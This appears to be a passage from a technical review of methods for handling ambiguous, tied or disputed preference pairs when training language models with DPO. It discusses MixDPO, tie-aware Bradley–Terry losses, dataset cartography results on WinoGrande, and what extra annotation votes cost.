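MixDPO, from Pang and colleagues, needs no votes because it sorts pairs by the gap between their AI ratings. It runs DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, starting with the widest. It then fine-tunes the model on only the chosen responses from the closer pairs, treating them as examples of good answers. This second step raises the probability of each chosen response directly, without pushing it away from a similar rejected one, so it avoids likelihood displacement.

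The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for LLaMA-3-8B after training on UltraFeedback, with length-adjusted rates in brackets. Selective DPO is the filter that deletes the pairs with the highest loss.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.8% (9.4%) | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 30.4% (8.9%) | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 36.7% (14.4%) | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on the first benchmark and worst on the second. On Qwen2.5-7B, it was almost level with Selective DPO. The cutoff also has a large effect. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1.5, which sent about half of the pairs to fine-tuning, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, below the starting model's 10.2%.

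They also compared their method directly with removal, in the cleanest such test among these methods. Three versions of the model began with the same DPO training on the clear pairs. One then continued with DPO on the close pairs, one was fine-tuned on the chosen responses from those pairs, and one had no further training. Fine-tuning gave a notably better length-adjusted win rate than leaving the close pairs out, with little loss in the raw win rate.

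This shows that the text in close pairs can be useful, but not that their labels are. Fine-tuning uses only the chosen response, so the model doesn't learn from the comparison, and for a true tie either response should work equally well. Comparing the three versions also doesn't show whether the same number of chosen responses from clear pairs would have helped as much. For a split pair, the method would train the model to imitate the answer one side preferred.

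### Giving ties their own probability

Other researchers have changed DPO so that it can learn from ties without having to pick a winner. They use a 1960s extension of the Bradley–Terry model that adds a constant α. If m is the score of A minus the score of B, A wins with probability σ(m − α), B wins with probability σ(−m − α), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With α at 1, two responses with equal scores tie 46% of the time, but if A leads by 3, the probability of a tie falls to 10%. The loss on a tied pair is lowest when m is zero, so training pulls the two scores together.

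Chen, Yang and colleagues found that adding ties to ordinary DPO slightly lowered translation quality, but that adding them to versions of DPO built on this model and a similar one did no noticeable harm. These versions work about as well as deleting the ties, and they can also recognize ties. Guo, Yin and colleagues use the same idea in TODO and report better results than with DPO. Both methods need someone to mark the ties, which many annotation forms don't allow, and a tie label can't represent a pair on which people have strong, opposing opinions.

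### Ambiguous examples in text classification

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) found evidence in *Dataset Cartography* that ambiguous data can be more valuable than clear data. They recorded the probability that a classifier gave to the correct label after each pass through the training data, and called an example ambiguous if this probability varied a lot.

One of their datasets was WinoGrande, where a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two options. These are the accuracies on WinoGrande itself and on an independent test of the same skill:

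| Training data | WinoGrande | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande gave better results on the independent test than training on the full dataset, and the researchers saw similar gains on three other datasets. But training failed completely when they kept only the most ambiguous examples and these made up less than a quarter of WinoGrande. Replacing a few of those examples with easy ones solved the problem.

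The result may not apply to preference pairs, because these examples were ambiguous to the model and not necessarily to people. In one, a dog runs up to Leslie and away from Lawrence because one of them has soap for its bath. The classifier's predictions varied, but few people would doubt that Lawrence has the soap. Such an example can teach the model something because it has a right answer that takes some reasoning to find, whereas a nearly tied preference pair has no right answer.

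Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested the nearest equivalent in preference data, the half of HH-RLHF whose loss varied most during training, and got the opposite result. But that half probably contained many wrong labels, while WinoGrande's creators had checked theirs rigorously. The lesson from text classification seems to apply best to difficult pairs with reliable labels, and a filter based on loss may delete these along with the ambiguous ones.

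### The cost of extra votes

The methods differ greatly in what they ask of a dataset:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Soft labels from vote shares | Several votes per pair |
| Average and spread for each response | Several votes per pair, ideally with the strength of each preference |
| Average and spread, with anchors | Several votes per pair and rough quality grades for single responses |
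| RGPO | Several votes per pair and a record of who cast them |
| DPO with ties | A label for ties |
| MixDPO | A rating for each response |
| Soft labels from an ensemble | One vote per pair and about ten reward models |
| Sampled votes | One vote per pair and a capable language model |

Four votes per pair cost four times as much as one, so a developer with a fixed budget can label fewer pairs. For learning the average preference, it is often better to spend the money on more pairs, because single votes on many similar pairs give the same expected result as soft labels, as long as the model doesn't memorize the individual votes. Extra votes are more useful when the developer wants to know which pairs people disagree on.

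That may not require extra votes on every pair. Zhang and colleagues point out that a distributional reward model is cheaper than collecting several annotations for the whole dataset, so a developer could train one on a sample of pairs with several votes each and use it to flag likely disagreements elsewhere. With current accuracy, many flags would be wrong. Repeating questions to the same people is cheaper still, but it can't show that different people disagree about a pair. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.
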